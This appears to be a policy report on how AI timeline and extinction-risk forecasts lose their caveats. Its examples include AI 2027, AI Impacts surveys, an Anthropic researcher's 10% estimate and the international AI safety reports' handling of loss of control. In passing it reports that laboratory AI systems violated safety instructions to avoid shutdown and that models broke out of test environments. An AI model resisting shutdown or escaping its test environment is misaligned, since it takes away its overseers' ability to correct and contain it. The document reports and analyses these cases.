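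Ord's sentence is well structured because it pairs an early date with a weak claim and a later date with a stronger one. But "can't rule out" is vague and could mean a 1% chance or a 30% chance. Numbers fix this without making the sentence much longer. For the restriction forecast, an adviser could tell a minister, "The typical expert sees a one-in-four chance by the end of 2028, and an even chance by the end of 2030." If there is time for another sentence, the adviser should add that the same expert sees a one-in-four chance of no restriction before 2035.

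## How one year or one percentage comes to stand for the whole forecast

A forecaster can publish a median, an interval and a condition and still be remembered for one number. Usually a journalist or an advocate picks the most striking figure and omits the rest, but AI 2027 singles out one year in its own title.

### The year in AI 2027's title

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds superhuman AI within a few years. In the introduction, they called the story their best guess, but also "one of many possible futures". They wrote two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and said they were not recommending any of it.

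Even a best guess can be improbable when it has many steps. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰), which readers can't tell from its title.

On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after AI 2027 was published, its forecasters added a note "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year", and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". So when they published the scenario, they thought AGI had less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which few people would guess from the title.

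The note explains what 2027 meant but doesn't give the medians. The words "somewhat longer" link to a web page about right-skewed histograms, which is the correct explanation, but hardly any minister will open it. The median years would have been more useful.

By then the scenario had reached the White House. Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read it, and Axios' *First look* (2026) also mentions him as a reader. This shows that the scenario got a senior official's attention, but not which date he took away from it.

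Journalists changed the story further. In *Inside the growing fear that AI could wipe out humanity*, Shulman (2026) retold a *Wall Street Journal* article for the newspaper Israel Hayom. She described AI 2027 as forecasting that AI systems would sideline humanity and "by the mid-2030s, decide people were expendable". That happens only in the "race" ending, and in mid-2030, several years earlier than she reported.

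In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a follow-up called AI 2040. This time the year was a policy target, because the group wants governments and companies to delay superintelligence until 2040. Someone who had seen only the two titles could easily think the group had pushed its forecast back by 13 years, but Kokotajlo's median in Ord's 2026 essay was 2030.

### What AI researchers were asked about extinction

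The most quoted extinction percentages come from surveys by Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. In 2023 they asked 1,321 researchers how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other respondents answered one of two variants of this question, and everyone answered a broader question about how good or bad AI's long-run effects would be.

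| Question in the 2023 survey | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Humans' inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| The long-run effect is extremely bad, if AI comes to outdo humans at every task | 5% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the third median shouldn't be higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent. But an advocate who wants a higher number can cite the median from the narrower question.

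Reporting the mean instead of the median changes the figure even more. The median answer to the first question was 5%, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2%, which is higher because some researchers gave very high answers. "One in twenty" and "about one in six" are both accurate summaries of the same 1,321 answers.

The most famous example comes from the 2022 survey. In a March 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, Yuval Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote that more than 700 researchers had taken part and that half saw a 10% or greater chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI systems. They compared this to boarding a plane when half its engineers think it has a 10% chance of crashing. Harris and Raskin also used the statistic in a widely watched talk, *The AI Dilemma*, but mentioned only extinction.

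The 10% was the median answer to the question about inability to control AI, which only 162 of the 738 respondents received. The essay didn't mention loss of control, so its wording was closer to the general question, whose median answer was 5%. Still, the overall impression wasn't far wrong, because 48% of the 2022 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome on the broader question about long-run effects.

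Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take the 2023 survey because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat.

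If many sceptics refused as Dietterich did, the survey would overstate researchers' concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of the people who didn't respond stayed away because of their opinions, though AI Impacts considers this unlikely. That would be roughly 1,700 of the 20,000 researchers invited, or 8.6%. If all of them would have answered 0%, and the actual respondents represent everyone else, the overall median would fall at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers. It would still be 5%, since 58% of respondents gave at least 5% on the question about long-run effects. The median was also 5% among researchers who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI.

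This answers the worry about who responded, but not Dietterich's point about framing. In an experiment the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million. Researchers are presumably better with small probabilities, but if they don't forecast for a living, their 5% could still mean "small, but I wouldn't rule it out".

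### One survey, several dates

The forecast in the 2023 survey was a 10% chance that machines would be able to outdo humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. For occupations, the 50% date was 2116. A headline writer could have used any of these three years without misreporting a number. The two 50% dates were also more than sixty years apart in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the gap is not specific to one sample.

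The date that spread was 2047, which RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, lists among its key findings. The review later warns that different framings produce substantially different results, but a staff member who copies the key finding can easily miss that warning.

These surveys are out of date because AI has advanced enormously since 2023. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey of AI researchers, more than half of whom favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This figure is a share of people, so it doesn't directly measure the probability of a disaster. It also combines researchers who want to slow development with those who want to stop it, and the two groups might support very different laws.

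Researchers' opinions have probably shifted since 2023, but the old and new questions are too different to measure by how much. In 2023, 35% of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, but only 5% chose "much slower", the nearest option to stopping.

The old extinction question is still in use, with very different respondents. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience answered a version with an added note about AI development being "unimpeded", and their mean answer was 50.5%. The organizers acknowledge that people who attend such an event are hardly typical. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers. The models learned from human writing, so their 10% probably reflects in large part what people have published. An official who reads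 only the titles of such papers could count it as one more expert opinion.

### What happened to Evan Hubinger's 10%

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI companies were building technology that "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Minutes after the news broke, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, backed him up on X, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10% but considered the risk from present models low.

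Much of the coverage omitted the ten-year limit. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* left it out of both the headline and the summary. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) also left it out of the headline, but quoted a BBC report that gave the limit in its first sentence. An earlier headline on a story by Shulman gave a "10% chance AI will kill all humans", which also turned a minimum into a point estimate.

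The headlines that kept "could" have a subtler problem, which is that they can be read as making a much weaker claim than Hubinger did. He said that AI could kill everyone, and separately that he put the chance of extinction above 10%. The headlines combined these into a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone, which might mean a 10% chance that it becomes capable of doing so.

The summary of Brown's (2026) Scripps News story, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, left out the probability. It said that, according to people in the industry, AI "could exterminate humanity within the decade". "Within the decade" could refer to Coxon's deadline of around 2030 or Hubinger's of September 2036.

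The deadline matters because it determines the yearly risk. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance is about 1% a year over ten years but only about 0.1% a year over a century. An official who has heard "10%" without a deadline can't work out the yearly risk.

Other estimates soon appeared beside Hubinger's. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two of them in a note and records how their assumptions differ. The table adds the figure from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* and one from the head of Anthropic, which Shulman repeats.

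| Who | Estimate | Event | Time limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Extinction | Ten years | None reported |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None reported | None reported |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | None reported | None reported |
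| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | None reported |

Ranking these forecasts by percentage would be a mistake. Williams's 70% over three years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 33% a year, which is more than thirty times Hubinger's 1% a year, even though 70% is only seven times Hubinger's overall 10%. Williams's figure also applies only if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown, so a legislator needs to hear that condition along with the number. Amodei's 25% may include disasters that most of humanity would survive.

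Almost immediately, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, included Hubinger's figure in a story about a legislative proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. To its credit, the site kept his remark that present models pose little risk. That remark is relevant to the proposal because it supports controls on future systems more than restrictions on today's.

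### Why the first number sticks

Corrections and caveats usually arrive after the number, and anchoring makes the number's effect hard to undo. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers. They asked each volunteer whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then to estimate the percentage. Although the wheel's number was obviously irrelevant, the median estimate was 25% among volunteers who saw it stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

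The order of relevant numbers matters too. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 when the same numbers ran from 8 down to 1. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. (The answer is 40,320.)

In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated this kind of experiment with four anchoring questions and more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, and found strong effects.

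Initial numbers influence professionals too. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale gave estate agents different asking prices for the same house, then had them inspect it and estimate its value. The agents' valuations differed by 41% of the difference in asking price, compared with 48% for business students. Most of the agents denied that the asking price had influenced them. In a 2006 study by Birte Englich and colleagues, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter, and those who rolled higher numbers chose longer sentences. Sean Campbell and Steven Sharpe found in 2009 that professional forecasts of American economic statistics stayed too close to the previous months' figures.

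Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, an AI forecast contains information, so someone who knows nothing about AI should move towards an expert's date. Anchoring is only the movement beyond what that information justifies. None of these experiments involved AI forecasts, so the size of the effect on officials is a guess. But if AI dates had the same effect as the asking prices, two officials who began with 2027 and 2040 would end up about five years apart after reading the same evidence.

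### Whether the attention is worth it

People usually defend a memorable number by arguing that readers would ignore a forecast without one. Vance, for example, might never have read a report called *Uncertainty in AI Timelines*. Kokotajlo and colleagues also have good reasons for being concrete. People can check dated predictions later, and writing out a whole scenario made the forecasters notice questions they had missed.

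Those reasons justify dates in the story, but the title did not need one. Part of the scenario's appeal must have come from the writing, since the forecasters recruited the blogger Scott Alexander to make it engaging. Nobody can tell how many readers it would have lost under another title.

AI Impacts makes a more modest case for percentages. Many people had assumed that nobody who works in AI worried about extinction, and a median of 5% shows that this was wrong. The group treats its survey figures as rough estimates, which should usually prompt urgent further analysis rather than decisions based on the exact numbers. This seems right. The difference between 5% and 10% hardly matters when the figure is used to prompt more analysis, though it matters a lot in a cost-benefit calculation.

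Warnings can also get attention without a number. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement gave no probability, but Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September. In September 2026 the researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and Semafor covered his warning prominently in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Leaving out a number didn't keep his meaning intact, because the headline was about extinction and his quoted words were about losing control.

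It is hard to know how much attention Hubinger's number drew by itself. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), TIME's cover story on the warnings, was mainly about Coxon, whose resignation would have been news anyway. But the percentage did give reporters a headline. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* jokingly compared it to the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs, and even that may have helped readers grasp its size.

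On balance, a striking percentage is worth using if it is stated with the event and the deadline. Putting a year in a title is harder to justify. If 2027 ends without AGI, many people will conclude that AI 2027 was wrong, even though its forecasters thought that outcome was more likely than not.

### Making a number harder to detach

The date and any condition should go in the same sentence as the number. Even a headline can have room for a time frame, as Tom's Hardware showed by including "in the next 10 years". A calendar date is safer than "within the next decade", which people can misquote as "within the decade". Hubinger could have written, "I think there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036, though today's models pose little risk." A condition should come first, as in "If nobody regulates or slows AI, …", because people who shorten a sentence tend to cut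 from the end.

Giving a second figure also helps, because it shows readers that the first isn't the whole forecast. AI 2027 could have given the median year beside the modal one. For the extinction survey, an adviser could write, "Half of the researchers gave 5% or less, but the average was 16%." The two figures need to be in the same sentence. Grace and colleagues put 2047 and 2116 in adjacent sentences of their summary, and people still quoted 2047 without 2116.

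Finally, forecasters should keep years out of titles, including those of slides and email attachments, and name the work after its subject, such as "a scenario of very fast AI progress". An adviser who has to pass on somebody else's title can immediately add a correction: "This is called AI 2027, but when its authors published it, they thought AGI would probably come after 2027."

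## How international scientific reports on AI present disagreement

A government that doesn't want to rely on one forecaster's number can turn to the two international scientific committees that now assess AI. One writes the International AI Safety Report ("the Safety Report"), which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. It covers emerging risks from the most capable systems. The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which covers topics ranging from farming to deepfakes but excludes military uses. Both follow the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has spent more than thirty years telling governments what climate scientists agree on.

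Committees are more likely to write that "experts disagree" than to reduce a forecast to one striking figure, which they rarely do. Readers can't tell from that phrase whether one expert in twenty disagrees or half of them do.

### Who writes the reports and who can change them

The Safety Report began with an interim edition in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. According to Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*, the experts disagreed about what AI could already do and about extreme risks such as mass unemployment and AI-enabled terrorism. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. Two short updates followed in October and November because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026.

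The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report, which a team of more than 30 people writes. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is not among the 29 countries. The panel comments on a draft, and the writers use the comments where they see fit. Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the result. A government can therefore object to a sentence through its nominee but can't remove it.

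The introduction to the 2026 edition describes a writing team of over 100 independent experts, but that figure includes the advisory panel. Reporting that 100 experts agree with the text would be wrong, because a disclaimer states that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio or any particular contributor.

Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, each edition should state clearly where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel* allows the text to note dissenting views if differences persist. In practice, the 2026 edition mostly attributes positions to "some experts" and "others", with citations that a determined reader could follow.

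The UN panel has fewer rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's task as documenting scientific consensus, disagreements and urgent gaps in knowledge. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and control the content. Maria Ressa, the journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, said at the UN launch briefing on 1 July that they had written the report in about a month and a half. A disclaimer describes the report as "a broad consensus" and states that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", but it doesn't identify the points on which members differed.

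Governments have much more power over the climate panel. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence. Delegates go through the summary line by line, with authors in the room to resist changes that the underlying chapters don't support. They then accept the chapters as a whole. If governments can't agree on a scientific point, the document can include the differing views under the panel's procedures.

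This process can remove a lot of content. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who had co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had cut most of the corresponding section of the summary. The chapter stayed in the full report, but few ministers read the chapters. At the UN briefing, Bengio cited the "political wrangling" over the climate panel's summaries as a reason to keep its AI counterpart separate from policy negotiations. He argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts.

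| | Safety Report | UN panel | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | More than 30 people under a chair | 40 experts with two co-chairs | Large teams of scientists |
| Governments' part in the text | Their nominees comment on a draft | None | They approve the summary line by line |
| Last word | The chair | The panel | Governments and authors together, for the summary |
| Treatment of dissent | "Some experts" and "others", with citations | A general disclaimer | Ratings of agreement, and differing views set out where necessary |
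| Time per full report | About a year | About six weeks for the first, preliminary one | Six to seven years |

A government that has approved a report's wording can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of some academics, an advantage the AI reports lack. But the climate panel's six-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. A cycle ending in July 2026 would have begun more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

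The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which experts would write the report and a separate advisory council could add footnotes with dissenting opinions or change the wording by a two-thirds vote. The footnotes are the better part of this proposal because they would show readers who disagreed and about what. Voting on the wording would bring back some of the bargaining that Bengio wants to avoid, and the text could still leave out the minority's views.

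### How the summaries describe loss of control

The Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. According to the full chapter in the 2026 edition, expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others find them likely enough to deserve attention given their severity. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Sceptics reply that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

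Bengio and colleagues also report that experts disagree about each of the three conditions for losing control of AI. The systems would need the abilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, and an environment that gave them the opportunity. Separating the conditions is useful to officials, who can influence the third by restricting where companies deploy AI and what permissions they give it.

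The three-page executive summary leaves out almost all of this. It defines loss of control, then says that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas. It doesn't mention that experts disagree about the likelihood, or that some of them have extinction in mind. A minister who reads only the summary could conclude that experts broadly agree about this risk, when it is one of the subjects they disagree about most.

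The January 2025 edition of the Safety Report described three groups of experts: those who thought loss of control implausible, those who thought it likely, and those who gave it a modest likelihood but worried about its severity. The 2026 edition describes only two, because it combines the last two groups into experts who think loss of control "sufficiently likely" to merit attention. That group could include both someone who gives loss of control a 2% chance and someone who gives it 70%.

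The United Nations report describes the same risk without mentioning the sceptics. Its executive summary states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", and that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. A later section adds that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, but it gives no starting level, so this could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% or from 10% to 30%.

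The UN report ends with examples of areas where the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including productivity, jobs, biological weapons and the environment. Loss of control is missing from the list, although the Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, calls its likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous". This omission is the UN report's most serious failure to fulfil its mandate. Its claims about laboratory behaviour may all be correct, but readers can't learn from them that informed people disagree about what such behaviour will lead to.

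### How they describe the effects on jobs

The Safety Report's summary says that some economists expect new jobs to offset losses, while others argue that widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. It omits a condition stated in the chapter, where the second group expects this if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. The omission makes the two groups seem to be making rival forecasts about the same future, when they may be describing different futures and could both be right.

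The summary also shortens the evidence. According to the chapter, research in the US and Denmark found no relationship between AI and overall employment, while several other studies found falling employment since late 2022 among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. The summary gives the first finding as "no effect on overall employment" and doesn't mention the two countries.

The UN panel interprets similar evidence differently. It contrasts a relative fall of about 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations with near-zero effects in Denmark, and concludes that the same technology can produce different results under different institutions. That may be true, but in its printed comparison the panel sets young Americans against Danish workers in general. The Safety Report suggests that age explains at least part of the contrast, since American research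 on overall employment also found no effect. A labour minister who relied on the UN version might study Danish institutions when the job market for graduates was the more urgent problem.

The UN report's executive summary introduces small errors when it restates findings from the chapters. The chapter on the economy states that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary changes this to "over 60% of jobs", gives the starting year as 1945, and omits that the figure is for the United States. None of these changes matters much alone, but together they make a national estimate look like an established global fact.

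The chapter gives numbers for economists' disagreement. Conservative estimates are that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years, and intermediate ones are that it will raise GDP by 5% to 7%. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel describes these forecasts as spanning "an order of magnitude", which fits the range between the first two but not the range including the third.

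The panel then cites a survey of economists and other experts, whose median forecast was about 1.2% a year by 2030. The main text describes this figure as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but a footnote describes it as productivity growth from all sources, which would leave much less for AI. Over five years, 1.2% a year adds up to about 6%, so a finance ministry that followed the main text could attribute all 6% to AI when the respondents meant only part of it.

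Readers also get conflicting accounts of why economists disagree. At the briefing, Bengio said it was typically because they have different views of where AI is going. The UN report's footnote says nearly the opposite, that most of the disagreement remains even when the experts assume the same AI progress. The Safety Report attributes the disagreement to differing views on whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. The footnote is based on a measured breakdown of experts' forecasts and agrees with the finding in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, so it deserves more weight than Bengio's remark at a press conference.

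### Progress to 2030

The 2026 Safety Report includes four scenarios for 2030, which it developed with the OECD.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that still struggles to learn new skills | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
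| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, and sets and revises its own plans | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Each scenario comes with a possible cause. For example, progress could stall because investment falls sharply, or accelerate because AI increasingly contributes to its own development. This is more useful than saying "the future is uncertain", because officials can ask how each scenario would affect their department and which developments would show that it was happening.

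The scenarios have no probabilities. Bengio and colleagues call all four "plausible", and the executive summary merges the first two into a single possibility that progress could "slow or plateau". A reader with nothing else to go on may give each of the four a 25% chance, or each of the three a 33% chance. For the last scenario, 25% by 2030 is a bold forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo would call it too low, while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey didn't reach 25% for AGI until 2039, even assuming that AGI arrives this century. (The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of that size.)

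Other parts of the same chapter contain probabilities. The pilot study on a threefold speed-up in AI progress comes closest to giving a probability for the fourth scenario, but it appears under a different heading. In another study, experts gave an even chance that AI would score 55% on the FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Five months after the Safety Report came out, the UN panel reported a top score of 88%.

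That forecast was badly wrong, but readers could see the error and adjust their view of the same experts' other forecasts. If an author calls four outcomes for 2030 plausible, from stagnation to human-level AI, no result could show that the author was wrong.

The United Nations report lists what to expect in the short, medium and long term, without dates or alternative scenarios. The list ends with self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration", and the chapter's main takeaway describes the field as moving towards agentic networks "and, ultimately, self-improving systems". Bengio conveyed the uncertainty more clearly at the briefing than the chapter does. He said that the report "really hammers" the uncertainty about future AI, and he described three possibilities: a plateau, a continued trend and an acceleration. He called the last "just one plausible scenario".

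The panel does print one range that contains a great deal of uncertainty, though few readers will notice. It cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. The Safety Report put this length at 30 minutes in its 2026 edition, for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Suppose the doubling continues from the start of 2026 to the start of 2030, which is 48 months:

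- With a doubling every seven months, the length doubles almost seven times and reaches about 58 hours, or seven working days.
- With a doubling every four months, it doubles twelve times and reaches 2,048 hours, or about a working year.

Policymakers would need very different policies for an AI that can do a week's work unaided than for one that can do a year's work. The panel writes only that AI agents will "soon" complete tasks lasting days or weeks if the trend continues.

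### What ratings of evidence and agreement would add

The climate panel describes disputed findings by rating evidence and agreement separately. It rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to the evidence's type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates agreement as low, medium or high. The panel uses both ratings to judge its confidence in the finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high. It has no fixed formula for combining them, but confidence rises as the evidence improves and as agreement grows. Where the panel knows enough, it can add one of its likelihood words or a numerical probability.

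Applied to the claims in the 2026 Safety Report, the ratings might look roughly like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI systems of early 2026 could not permanently escape human control | Medium | High |
| Future AI systems will permanently escape human control | Limited | Low |
| AI had not yet reduced overall employment | Medium | Medium |
| AI will greatly reduce employment if it surpasses people at nearly all tasks | Limited | Medium |

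Other people would fill in some cells differently, but they would be arguing about a particular claim. The first two rows would fit in an executive summary, and they would have kept readers from taking the reassurance about current systems as a view about future ones. Officials can also see from the ratings which claims new evidence is most likely to overturn. For instance, the first row needed rechecking after AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments.

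A rating of "low agreement" doesn't show how many experts hold each view, and for AI it is unclear whose agreement should count. Computer scientists, economists and professional forecasters give systematically different answers about AI risk, so a writing team could raise its agreement rating just by inviting fewer kinds of people. The ratings also don't give probabilities, so the writing team would still have to ask experts for numbers and publish the spread.

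### The main criticisms and the authors' replies

Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* argues that the UN panel presented a "smoothed broad consensus" when its mandate was to document disagreement. It says that forty experts from different fields and regions were bound to disagree, and that a scientific panel is valuable because it can make such disagreements visible. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the report's true value lies in its high degree of consensus, which gives governments a shared starting point.

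At the United Nations briefing, Ressa defended the report by arguing that consensus makes it cautious. She called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on". The second description is inconsistent with the disclaimer that members need not endorse every point. Reporting only a minimum also leaves out how much members disagree. If 40 members put the chance of a catastrophe at anything from 0.1% to 30%, the only minimum they can all accept is 0.1%. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention also needs to know about the 30% estimate and how many members are near each end of the range.

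The panel had a fair excuse, since its 40 members had never worked together and had only six weeks. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The panel could improve that report with little effort by having each member privately answer a dozen precise questions and publishing the distribution of answers.

Another complaint is false balance, or giving unequal views equal space. The Safety Report is open to this complaint because it uses the phrase "some experts … others", which can describe a lone dissenter and a large majority in the same way. The introduction to the 2026 edition states that *most* experts expect AI to keep improving, but it gives the scenario in which progress stalls as much space as the one in which it continues. Bengio himself told the UN briefing that there was "no evidence" for a plateau, though he added that the following month AI companies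 could hit a wall.

He explained the missing probabilities by saying that nobody has a crystal ball, and that decision-makers should choose policies that work in every plausible scenario. In the foreword to the Safety Report, he also presents the new scenarios and forecasts as helping policymakers understand the range of outcomes. Both points are reasonable for a cheap policy that does well in all four scenarios, but most serious policies aren't like that. Retraining millions of workers would be wasteful if progress stalled and inadequate if it accelerated, so a government has to estimate the probabilities itself if the scientists don't provide them.

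Neither report assigns a range of probabilities to words such as "likely". The Safety Report's summary, for example, says that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" and gives no number. There is no real published defence of this omission, and it would be the easiest fault to fix, because the writers could state the number they have in mind.

Critics also question the choice of authors. Tech Policy Press wants the UN panel's members to disclose their interests individually and in detail, though it stresses that it has no evidence of capture by industry. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, while the press release describes all 40 as independent of any company. Members can speak sincerely for themselves even if their employer has a stake in the findings, but readers should know which four work for these companies.

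The Safety Report's list of contributors is good evidence against the charge that it excludes sceptics. Sayash Kapoor, a member of its writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, have argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable for policy. The other senior advisers include Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take the AI Impacts survey because of its framing, and Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are among the best-known scientists warning of catastrophe. Unfortunately, the text rarely shows which of them holds which view.

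The two reports also overlap considerably, despite having separate sponsors. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, two of the Safety Report's senior advisers sit on the UN panel, and the UN report cites the Safety Report repeatedly. An official who finds the same claim in both shouldn't count it as two independent confirmations. It is better to follow the citation to the original study and check the full chapter for any disagreement or condition the summary left out.

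## What happens to trust and action when experts are shown to disagree

A committee may play down its disagreements for fear that officials who see them will stop trusting the experts or put off acting. That fear is more justified when experts contradict each other than when they agree that they are unsure. People usually react worse if one forecaster puts the chance of an AI disaster at 10% and another puts it at 40% than if both say it is between 10% and 40%.

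### Admitting uncertainty

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, everyone read an official estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others also read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence.

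In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues later tested COVID-19 figures on 10,519 people in 12 countries. They then ran a British study of 2,309 people, some of whom saw a forecast of the next week's deaths. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each kind of caveat changed trust compared with no caveat.

| Experiments | Trust in the number: range | Trust in the number: vague caveat | Trust in the source: range | Trust in the source: vague caveat |
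|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four online experiments | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| COVID-19, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 | Not detectable | −0.09 |
| COVID-19, UK, including forecasts | Not detectable | −0.25 | Not detectable | Not detectable |

So a numerical range does little harm to trust, and less than a vague caveat does. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of the earlier work concludes that giving the public numerical uncertainty "is fine". That seems right, but one reason may be that readers hardly notice the uncertainty. The British forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. People who saw the range rated the number no more uncertain than people who saw only the 591. In one of the online experiments, halving or doubling the range made no detectable difference to how uncertain the number seemed. An adviser can give a minister a range with little risk to the adviser's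 reputation, but the minister may not notice how wide it is.

A single hedging word has even less effect. Writing that unemployment fell "by an estimated 116,000" didn't make the figure seem less certain to readers, so "AGI is estimated to arrive in 2030" probably sounds much like "AGI will arrive in 2030".

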